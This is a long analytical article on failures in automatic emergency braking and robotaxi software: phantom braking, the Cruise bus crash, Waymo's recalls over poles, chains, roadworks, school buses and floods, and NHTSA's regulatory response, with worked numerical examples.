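Like Uber's one-second delay in Tempe, the filter reduced false braking but caused late or missed responses to real hazards. Newer imaging radars can measure height, which helps separate a bridge from a truck. A camera can also confirm that a stationary echo is a vehicle, but only if its software recognises the vehicle, and an overturned truck may not resemble anything in the training data.

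Lidar avoids much of this difficulty because it measures shape as well as distance, so a truck does not blend into a bridge in a lidar scan. Software still has to group the points correctly, though. Brad Templeton, a former consultant to Google's project, therefore went too far when he told the Washington Post, as CarAdvice reported, that lidar will never fail to detect a train or truck, even if it cannot identify it.

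### Shadows and pictures of cyclists

A camera can judge the height of a bridge, but it can mistake a pattern of light for a solid object, as with the shadows in the Tesla complaints. Truck drivers have described the same problem to regulators. *NHTSA*, an article on automatic braking in the trucking magazine Land Line, mentions false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a curve.

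Pictures are harder, because the camera is right about what they show. Suppose a van 15 metres ahead has a photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors, 90 centimetres tall. A detector trained on real cyclists may well report one, with high confidence. If the system then estimates distance from a typical height of 1.75 metres, it places the cyclist at

15 × 1.75 ÷ 0.9 = 29 metres,

which is 14 metres beyond the doors. If the van brakes, the cyclist seems to brake too.

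More camera frames do not help much, because the photograph on the van looks like a cyclist in every one. Radar doesn't expose the error either, since it detects a solid object in the same direction, which seems to confirm what the camera detected. Lidar is more useful because it measures a flat surface, whereas a real cyclist would stick out from the van. Software that uses only cameras can check whether the cyclist ever moves relative to the van.

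A rule that deletes any cyclist whose outline lies inside a van's would be simple but dangerous, because a real cyclist riding close behind a van also appears inside its outline. The safer design keeps the cyclist on the list of detected objects until the measured depth or movement shows that it is a picture, and leaves extra distance in the meantime. The extra distance makes little difference, because the car has to keep clear of the van anyway. A life-size picture on the side of a parked van causes more trouble, because the planner may slow the car for a rider who seems about to enter the lane.

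### A radar with the wrong position

In November 2026, the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks because their automatic emergency braking could respond to the wrong vehicles. The objects are real in this case, but the software misplaces them. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* quotes recall documents saying that the radar may treat stationary or slow objects in the left lane as relevant to the truck.

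According to Land Line, the radar software fails to save its settings and returns to a default radar position that is farther left than the real one. This alone does not seem to explain the fault. If the software assumes the radar is farther left than it is, it should also place every object too far left, which would move vehicles from the right lane into the truck's path. Either the article reverses the direction or the setting also affects something else, such as the radar's angle.

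Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the trucks, or about six, have the defect. By 4 November it had already received eight warranty claims and eight reports, though several may concern the same truck. Nobody had reported an injury. Dealers will correct the fault with new software. More training data would not have helped, because the radar had detected the objects correctly.

False braking has had worse results in heavy trucks. NHTSA has been investigating Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle, some of which ended with the truck stopped in its lane. According to Land Line, the agency had reviewed hundreds of reports of false activations, including 24 that involved a crash and one that involved a death. These reports do not establish that false braking caused the crashes, but the contrast with Tesla's record of no crashes is large.

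### The delayed rule on automatic braking

Regulators face the same trade-off when they decide how well automatic emergency braking must work. In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that requires it on all new light vehicles from September 2029. The systems must activate at up to 90 mph and avoid vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. The announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is still a proposal open to public comment.

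NHTSA's main reason was that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact with obstacles at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its risks. Higher speeds make missed obstacles and false braking harder to separate. Braking at 9 metres per second squared, a car needs 10 metres to stop from 30 mph and 90 metres from 90 mph. The bridge in the earlier example is 24 degrees above the radar's line of travel at 10 metres but only 3 degrees at 90 metres. To stop in time from 90 mph, the system has to decide whether to brake while a bridge and a stopped truck still look alike.

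Land Line also quotes a concern in the notice that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, their cars. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety campaign group that calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The comparison is only partly fair, because most robotaxis carry lidar and drive at city speeds, while the rule applies to cheap sensors on every new car.

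### Driverless cars that other drivers hit from behind

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues that phantom braking also causes crashes in driverless cars. *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, which she wrote with Bauchwitz, examines more than 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California between December 2021 and November 2023 (summarised in Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests*, 2025). In nearly half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind, about twice the share among human drivers. Cummings attributes about half of all the crashes to cars detecting objects that did not exist, and only 10% to cars failing to detect real ones.

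The share of rear-end crashes can be calculated from the records, but their cause is harder to establish. A crash report can show that a car stopped suddenly, but not whether it stopped for a nonexistent object or because it wrongly predicted that a real pedestrian would step out. Land Line reports that, according to the study, the companies tend to blame inattentive drivers behind their cars.

A later study by IIHS suggests another explanation for the high share. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study also found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 25 of them. Over the same distance,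 Waymo's cars would have 32 crashes and be hit from behind in 15, or

15 ÷ 32 = 47%.

That is nearly half, about twice the human share, even though these cars are hit from behind less often than human drivers are. The share can be high simply because other kinds of crash fell further. This doesn't rule out phantom braking, since the number might be lower than 15 without it. The figure also covers only Waymo, while Cummings's data include Cruise and Zoox. In early 2025, NHTSA was investigating Zoox over sudden braking that had led to rear-end collisions.

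Cummings accepts that her crash rates are weaker evidence than her analysis of causes. She calculated about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo, 3,000 for Cruise and 4,000 for Zoox, compared with 224 for human drivers. But the companies have to report even minor contacts. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 driverless and supervised crashes were serious enough for a police report, according to Carrier Management (2026). If the human figure counts only crashes reported to the police, the comparable Waymo rate would be 22% of 1,000, or 220, which is about the same. IIHS counted 64 crashes that serious in about 50 million driverless miles, or 128 per 100 million.

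Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that Waymo's reduction in crashes varies by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco.

The companies' direct replies to Cummings have done little to show how many of the cars had braked for nothing. London Reconnections reports that Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, questioned an earlier version of her analysis on LinkedIn and offered to help with it, and that she offered in return to help him understand basic statistics.

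Hard braking can also injure people without a collision, and crash statistics don't include those cases. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes workplace records that TechCrunch obtained. Transdev, a company that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking, and one driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after unexplained braking. Some of these cars may have braked for real hazards.

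Cummings worries most about driverless trucks, because a truck that brakes hard at highway speed can jackknife, with the trailer swinging round towards the cab. Waymo's record can't be used to assess that risk, because it comes from cars, mostly on city streets, where a false stop usually causes only minor damage.

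## Articulated buses, towed trucks, poles and chains

Between 2023 and 2025, Waymo and General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, issued four recalls after their driverless cars drove into a city bus, a pickup truck, a utility pole, and chains and gates. The recalls took no cars off the road because the companies owned all the affected cars and had already installed new software in them by the time they filed their reports with NHTSA. None of the collisions injured anyone.

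### A bus that bends in the middle

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus (one with two sections connected by a flexible joint) pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco, then slowed to a halt. The car braked too late and hit the bus from behind at about 10 mph. Cruise called the damage minor in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, while The Star's *GM's Cruise recalls 300 self-driving vehicles to update software after bus crash* (2023) called it moderate.

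Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the error. The car first detected both sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The software still predicted that the front section would continue forward in traffic and the rear section would follow. The bus began to slow within a few seconds, but the prediction depended on the front section, which the sensors could no longer detect.

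Suppose the bus and the car are both travelling at 8 metres per second, 10 metres apart, and the bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared. In three seconds, the bus covers

8 × 3 − ½ × 2 × 3² = 15 metres,

but software that expects a constant speed predicts 24. The error is 9 metres, nearly the whole gap.

Both parts of the prediction are sensible in other situations, since a tracker should remember a briefly hidden vehicle and the front of a bus normally shows where the back will go. But the front of a bus cannot drive on while the back slows down, so the rear section's movement was strong evidence of what the front was doing. Cruise's software relied on outdated observations for too long, which is the opposite of the error in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded an object's past too readily.

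Cruise filed its report on 3 April 2023. The recall covered 300 vehicles, all of which had received corrected software on 25 March, two days after the crash. Cruise concluded from its tests that the problem would not recur, but did not describe what it had changed.

Cruise also argued that the problem was exceptionally rare, partly because its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. But it had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023, so only the miles driven in the ten weeks after that release are evidence of how often the fault causes a crash. Cruise did not report the mileage for that period.

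### A pickup that did not follow its tow truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned to one side, which kept the pickup at a constant angle to the tow truck. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, with the pickup sticking out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept driving, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and both collisions happened at low relative speed.

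In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo did not say what path the software had predicted.

The software may have assumed that a vehicle moves along its own length, as nearly all vehicles do. The end of the pickup nearest the tow truck was further to the left than the end that stuck out, so its length pointed forwards and to the left. Suppose the angle was 15 degrees and the tow truck was driving at 10 metres per second. The software would then predict that the pickup was moving left at

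10 × sine of 15° = 2.6 metres per second.

If the pickup stuck out 1.5 metres into the car's lane, it would seem about to clear the lane in 0.6 seconds.

Alternatively, the software may have treated the pickup as a trailer. A trailer swings out of line in a turn and then falls in behind the vehicle pulling it, so the software would predict that the pickup would do the same. It could repeat this prediction at every reading, however long the pickup stayed out of line. Waymo emphasized that the angle persisted, which seems to fit this explanation slightly better.

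In both cases, the pickup's tracking history would have contradicted the prediction, since the pickup had not moved sideways. A mismatch between orientation and motion could also cause errors in the radar method that Roos and colleagues proposed. The method treats such a mismatch as a sign of a ghost, so it might dismiss a real pickup towed at an angle.

Waymo installed new software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and in February filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles. The affected software dated back to March 2022. That supports Waymo's claim that such a combination of vehicles is very rare, but does not show that the new software would handle another one.

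### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7794* (2024) gives the time as 11:47 a.m. and the speed as 8 mph. From that speed, a car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared stops in about 2 metres, so the car had plenty of time to respond to a fixed object in daylight.

The sensors had detected the pole, but the perception system had given it a low "damage score", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Waymo does not define the term, but the score presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs some such estimate to avoid stopping for every plastic bag. Suppose the planner steers only around objects that score above 5 out of 100. The car should then drive through weeds that score 2 and avoid a pole that scores 90. If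 the perception system also gave the pole a 2, the car would drive into it.

The low score caused a collision only because three other conditions were also present. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and Waymo's map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The pole was also in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided, such as a parked vehicle.

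A safety blogger asks in *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) how a low score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. The fault may have gone unnoticed because a collision also required the other three conditions. Most poles stand behind a kerb, where the map keeps the car away from them whatever their score. If each of the three conditions applied independently to one pole in 50, a car would hit only one in 125,000 of the poles with a wrong score. A test that counts collisions would probably miss the fault, but checking the scores given to poles directly could have found it in an afternoon. The conditions are not actually independent, because alleys often have no kerbs and have poles at the side where a car pulls over.

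The recall covered 672 vehicles, Waymo's entire fleet according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and similar permanent objects, and added hard road edges around them to the map. All the cars had both updates by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. The map update helps only with poles that Waymo has mapped, so the cars still rely on the software to avoid newly installed ones.

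### Chains across car parks

The fourth recall followed repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation of Waymo on 13 May 2024 with *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), which reported 22 incidents, including 17 crashes. Ten days later, the agency wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

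Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and mentions 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. It attributes them either to how the automated driving system detected a barrier, such as a chain, or to what the system did next. The report doesn't specify whether the software missed the chains, detected them too late, or detected them and drove on.

A chain is hard to detect at a distance. If a lidar's rows are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a chain 3 centimetres thick could hang between two of them. But at 5 metres the rows are less than 2 centimetres apart, so at least one should land on the chain.

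One car hit a chain in Santa Monica at 4 mph (NHTSA, *Report 30270-7729*, 2024), and another hit one in Tempe at 2 mph (NHTSA, *Report 30270-6838*, 2023). A car can stop well within a metre at such speeds, so distance was probably not the main difficulty. Darkness does not explain all the collisions either, since the one in Tempe happened at about ten in the morning. The software may have discarded the few lidar points on a chain as noise, or treated the chain as harmless, as it did the pole. Waymo's report gives neither explanation.

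Gates can cause a different error. In one crash report filed with NHTSA, a Waymo car stopped outside a gate, let an SUV out and then drove in, and the gate's arm swung down onto the car. The car had evidently responded to the gate, so the software probably failed to predict that it would close, an error that more lidar points would not have prevented.

A chain across the entrance to a car park usually means that the car park is closed. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA counted chains and gates that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, along with signs and signals. A car that detects a chain only as an obstacle might try to drive around it.

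Waymo released the final software update on 7 November 2024 and installed it in every car by 26 December. It filed the recall in May 2025 and said the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, a weaker claim than Cruise's that the bus problem would not recur.

Waymo's cars hit at least six more chains between April and September 2025. In Tempe, a car moving at 2 mph hit a metal chain across the entrance to a lot (NHTSA, *Report 30270-10631*, 2025), and a similar collision happened in Phoenix (*Report 30270-11297*). The other four collisions were in Tempe (*Report 30270-10891*), Los Angeles (*Report 30270-11239* and *Report 30270-11193*) and Austin (*Report 30270-11805*).

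The six collisions in the first nine months of 2025 occurred at about the same monthly rate as the 16 in the two years before, though the earlier figure also includes gates. But the fleet had grown from 444 cars in the first Waymo recall to more than 1,500 by May 2025, so collisions per car probably fell. The comparison is rough, partly because the threshold for reporting minor crashes rose in June 2025, according to IIHS. It fits Waymo's claim of a reduction, although collisions clearly continued.

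### Where each failure arose

The table assigns the failures to the stages described in the first section. It includes the damage score in classification because both determine what kind of thing the planner has to respond to.

| Object | Detection | Classification | Path prediction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | Worked, until the rear hid the front | Worked | Failed: relied on the hidden front section | Braked late because of the prediction |
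| Towed pickup | Worked | Not reported | Failed: misled by the pickup's angle | Hit the pickup because of the prediction |
| Utility pole | Worked | Failed: low damage score | Not relevant | Did not avoid the pole |
| Chains | Not reported | Not reported | Not relevant | Not reported |
| Gate arm that came down | Apparently worked | Apparently worked | Probably failed | Entered as the gate was about to close |

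Chains are the only objects in this section that the sensors may have missed altogether. In the Cruise crash, the software had already recognised that the bus could bend, so more labelled pictures of buses would not have prevented the collision. Simpler software that tracked the bus as a single box might have braked in time.

NHTSA could probably fill some of the gaps in the table, because in May 2024 it asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predicted paths for other road users, with further views of the perception data where necessary. The public recall report doesn't include any of this material.

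### Correcting a whole fleet at once

Cruise argued that software recalls will become common and that this is a strength. When a human driver hits a pole, at most that driver learns from it, but a robotaxi company can change the behaviour of every car it owns, faster and more completely than any campaign could educate human drivers. Cruise took two days to do this after the bus crash, and Waymo took 16 days after the pole crash and 32 after the pickup crash.

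The fix for chains took much longer, with just over two years between the first collision on NHTSA's list and the day the last car received the update. Waymo wrote that it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its investigation. A company can install an update quickly once its engineers have found a solution, but finding one may be much harder for a thin chain than for a faulty assumption about buses.

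Cars that run the same software also make the same errors. Suppose one human driver in 1,000 would hit the towed pickup. If drivers act independently, the chance that two in a row would hit it is one in a million. But if two cars run the same software and approach the pickup in the same way, a second collision is almost certain after the first. In Phoenix, the second collision came within minutes, before Waymo could have changed anything.

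An update can spread a fault as easily as a correction. Cruise's January release put the bus fault in every recalled vehicle, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault involving school buses that also came with a particular release. The advantage over human drivers therefore depends on how well a company tests each update before installing it everywhere.

After the fourth recall, a Waymo spokesperson told the San Francisco Chronicle (2025) that the company's record of reducing injuries over tens of millions of miles showed that its technology was making roads safer. This is a reasonable defence against judging the company by a few low-speed collisions with chains. But it does not show whether a particular fix works, because such collisions are too rare and minor to affect the injury rate.

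### Whether a fix covers more than the last crash

Critics of this approach object that each update corrects only the type of object that a car has already hit. This is a bigger problem if the remaining errors are spread across many rare types. Suppose ten fairly common types of unusual object cause half of a fleet's collisions with such objects, and 1,000 rare types cause the other half in equal numbers. Correcting the ten common types would halve the collisions, but then correcting ten rare ones would remove only 1% of those that remain. Progress would be slow after the first few recalls unless each correction also covered types that no car had yet encountered.

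Some evidence supports the objection. On 13 May 2024, four months after every Waymo car had the update for towed vehicles, someone in Phoenix filmed a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while following a tree on a trailer. NHTSA later asked Waymo how its software accounts for normally stationary objects that it detects as moving. But the agency listed no collision, and a moving tree may cause a different software error than a pickup towed at an angle. The video suggests that the update did not cover towed objects in general, but it does not show that the update failed at what Waymo designed it to do.

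Thin barriers are a closer comparison. In April 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cord someone had stretched across the road and tied to a plastic chair, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10602* (2025). *Report 30270-11546* records that another hit a fallen utility line hanging in its lane in Phoenix that August. The Phoenix car was travelling at 29 mph, much faster than any of those that hit chains. Gentle braking from that speed takes about 28 metres, so the difficulty of detecting a thin object at a distance would matter much more here. A human driver might also have missed a dark cable at 8:15 pm.

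Some fixes were broader than others. Waymo's software update after the pole crash covered all poles and pole-like permanent objects, and its map update included poles that no car had hit. Cruise claimed only that its "specific issue" would not recur. The broadest fix would be a system that avoids any solid object without classifying it, but a chain may be too thin for the cells of an occupancy grid, and it would not have corrected the predictions of how the bus and the pickup would move.

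A developer could measure this breadth by testing each update on related objects that it did not use to design the correction. For the towed pickup, these might include a boat that overhangs its trailer, a car on a tow rope and a trailer with a flat tyre that drags to one side. Better predictions for all of them would be evidence that the correction is general. Cruise simulated variations of its bus crash, but it used them to show that the collision was unlikely, and its account includes no tests with other vehicles that bend, such as a tractor with two trailers.

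NHTSA closed its investigation of Waymo in July 2025, citing its analysis of the data and the recalls for the pole and the barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 that involved crashes and one that involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. At least five of the six later chain collisions had already happened when the investigation closed.

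## Robotaxi failures at school buses, floods, roadworks and smoke

A car only has to avoid a chain or a pole, but at a closed freeway lane or a stopped school bus, cones, signs or flashing lights also change what drivers may do. Waymo filed five recalls over situations of this second kind between December 2025 and November 2026. Similar incidents with school buses and freeway roadworks continued after every affected car had received new software.

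### Three attempts to keep cars out of closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways in November 2025, first in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The table lists the cases Waymo reported in 2026 of its robotaxis driving into closed freeway lanes and roadworks. The spring figures come from Waymo's June recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn figures come from a later filing summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

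| Date in 2026 | Incursions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Car passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Cars passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars drove through coned-off roadworks |

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. The Phoenix roadworks were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have found out about them before its cars arrived. A month later, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in one day. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo car that drove through roadworks that May, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police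 chased it before it left the freeway.

Waymo stopped freeway rides again and in June recalled 3,871 cars, all those able to use freeways without a driver. It updated their software to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in roadworks. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered roadworks. It began to return to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the new software by 29 June.

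Waymo's autumn count starts on 1 October, but even a summer without incursions would have been weak evidence that the fix worked. The June filing names three days with incursions in roughly the first six months of freeway service, or one every two months. If such days occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 98 days from 25 June to 30 September is

*e*^(−98 ÷ 60) = 20%,

even if the new software made no difference at all.

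On 6 November, as a third approach, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways so they would meet fewer closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three more cars drove into roadworks three days later. The 11 autumn incursions took place over 40 days and the 13 spring ones over 38. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because Waymo's freeway service had expanded to Austin in the meantime, but this can't be determined from the counts alone.

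### California's restriction and the November recalls

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department acted because similar incidents had followed the restrictions and corrections introduced after 18 May.

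The DMV cited two recent incidents. In one, three Waymo cars entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the DMV's dates as 5 and 6 November. Waymo's recall filing dates a group of three incursions to 9 November, and it is unclear whether those were the Burlingame cars.

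The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It in effect removes freeways from Waymo's operational design domain, but the company can still carry passengers on city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

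Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market the same day, although California's order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin. It continued to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. On 19 November, it filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. That recall still had no remedy in late November, and Waymo was offering no freeway rides, according to AutoSpies.

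The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, an officer at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

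The car had detected the officer and obeyed the signal to stop. The order still applied when a truck blocked the car's view of the officer, but the software apparently either had not stored it or gave it too little weight. The error resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions.

### Recognising a cone but not a closure

In its June filing, Waymo attributes the incursions to its software failing to recognise the roadworks, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

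According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. Taken literally, this describes a perception failure in which the software either missed the signs or detected them without identifying them.

The Bay Area incursions are harder to classify because the filing lists both faults as possible causes. Suppose a planner adds up penalties for each path it could take. It assigns 30 points to passing close to a stopped car and 20 to crossing a line of cones, so it chooses to cross the cones. The perception system has worked perfectly in this example, but the penalty for crossing the cones is too low, given that people may be working behind them. Raising that penalty to 200 would correct the choice without any change to the detector.

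The software might also detect every cone and still not recognise that the lane is closed. Cones are common in driving data, but drivers infer a closure from how the cones are arranged. If the software treats cones only as obstacles, it will treat the gap between two of them as free road. An occupancy grid would have the same limitation, since it represents only where things are. This counts as a perception failure only if the perception system is supposed to report closed lanes as well as objects.

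The map can make the error more likely. Infobae explains that driverless cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and a sudden change to the road can make the map differ from what the sensors measure. On a freeway the map is usually right, so software that relies on it will usually be right too, except when a crew has closed a lane at night.

The June update addressed both recognition and priority, and it made cars slow down inside roadworks in case both failed. The autumn incursions are therefore hard to interpret. One part of the fix may have been too weak, or the cars may have met kinds of closure that Waymo had not covered. In describing the November recall, Waymo mentions only "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it.

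### A school bus that the cars stopped for and then passed

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side, is out, because children may be crossing in front of the bus, where approaching drivers cannot see them. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses. According to a letter from NHTSA, a Waymo car prompted the investigation when it approached from a side street and passed in front of a bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out.

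Waymo recalled 3,067 cars that December, explaining that some had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then driven on too early. Its software is designed to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and drove on to make room.

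The perception system had therefore detected the bus, and the car had responded correctly at first. The car then made a faulty prediction, and a rule that made sense in other situations overrode a more important one.

Waymo installed an update in all the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It attributed 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. But Austin's school district listed 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. Waymo installed the update in stages, so some of the cars involved in the later passes may not have received it yet.

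That explanation cannot account for NHTSA's later findings. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Anews, most of the incidents in the agency's earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported the update complete.

This is strong evidence that the cars continued to pass school buses, but not that the update had no effect. Suppose there were ten violations a month in the two months before the update, and the update cut the rate by 75%. If schools were open for nine months between the update and the review, there would be

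2 × 10 = 20 violations before the update

9 × 2.5 = 22.5 after it

so most violations would come after even a large improvement. The calculation assumes that the agency's count runs up to the review.

Some of the later violations may also have had another cause, even if Waymo fixed the fault it described. The recall covered cars that stopped and then drove on, but a car that never recognised the stop arm would need a different correction. NHTSA's review is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate and why the violations continued.

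Waymo also argued that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians, because its sensors worked normally throughout. How well this protects them depends on the car's speed. A child who runs out at 3 metres per second, starting 2 metres to the side, reaches the car's path in about 0.7 seconds. A car moving at 5 mph can stop within a metre, but one at 25 mph covers more than 7 metres in that time. A car that has just pulled away will usually be moving at closer to 5 mph, but one that never stopped may be going faster.

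### Flood water that a car detected and smoke that it may not

The flood recall shows the difference between a perception failure and a bad decision most clearly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

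One way to locate such an error is to ask whether the car would still have made it with a correct description of the scene. The San Antonio car already had a largely correct description, since it had identified the water as a possible danger. Strictly speaking, then, the failure was in how it responded. The software had no effective rule requiring the car to stop when the road might be impassable.

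However, the report "might be too deep" is uncertain, because flood water looks much the same at 10 centimetres deep as at 60, and a camera or lidar above it cannot easily measure the bottom. Slowing down gives the sensors more time, but extra readings of the same surface reveal little about the depth. Stopping is also risky on a fast road, where the driver behind may not expect it. Engineers may have designed the planner as if the uncertainty would resolve as the car got closer.

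Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, rather than to correct the software. Every car had these limits on the day of the incident. Such limits can exclude only the floods that an operator can predict. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe the permanent remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports, which suggests that the April limits were too narrow.

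In July 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox issued a software recall over smoke (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). A perception system may fail to detect heavy smoke and indicate to the planner that the road is clear, or it may mistake smoke for something solid. Either would be a perception failure in the strict sense, because even a planner that responds perfectly to a false description will do the wrong thing.

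Missing the smoke is usually the worse of these errors, because heavy smoke can hide firefighters and hoses, and the fire itself may be close to the road. Developers have a reason to make their software ignore exhaust, but a filter tuned for that could also remove readings of smoke from a burning building.

### NHTSA's letter and the long tail

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" (quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency said these were not rare "edge cases" and asked for solutions by the end of the month, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous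 Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026).

This challenges the defence that such failures come from a long tail of scenes too rare for any developer to have prepared for, and that some errors are unavoidable until the cars have encountered more such scenes.

But a large fleet regularly meets rare scenes as well as rare objects. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, its cars meet more than 50 a week, or 2,600 a year. A developer with that many recordings cannot easily argue that it lacks examples. Cones, flares and flashing lights are also standardised so that drivers recognise them quickly, so they are a poor comparison for a mattress or a unicycle.

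Rarity is an even weaker explanation for the school bus and flood failures. A software release caused Waymo's cars to start driving past stopped school buses, and the car in the San Antonio flood had identified the hazard.

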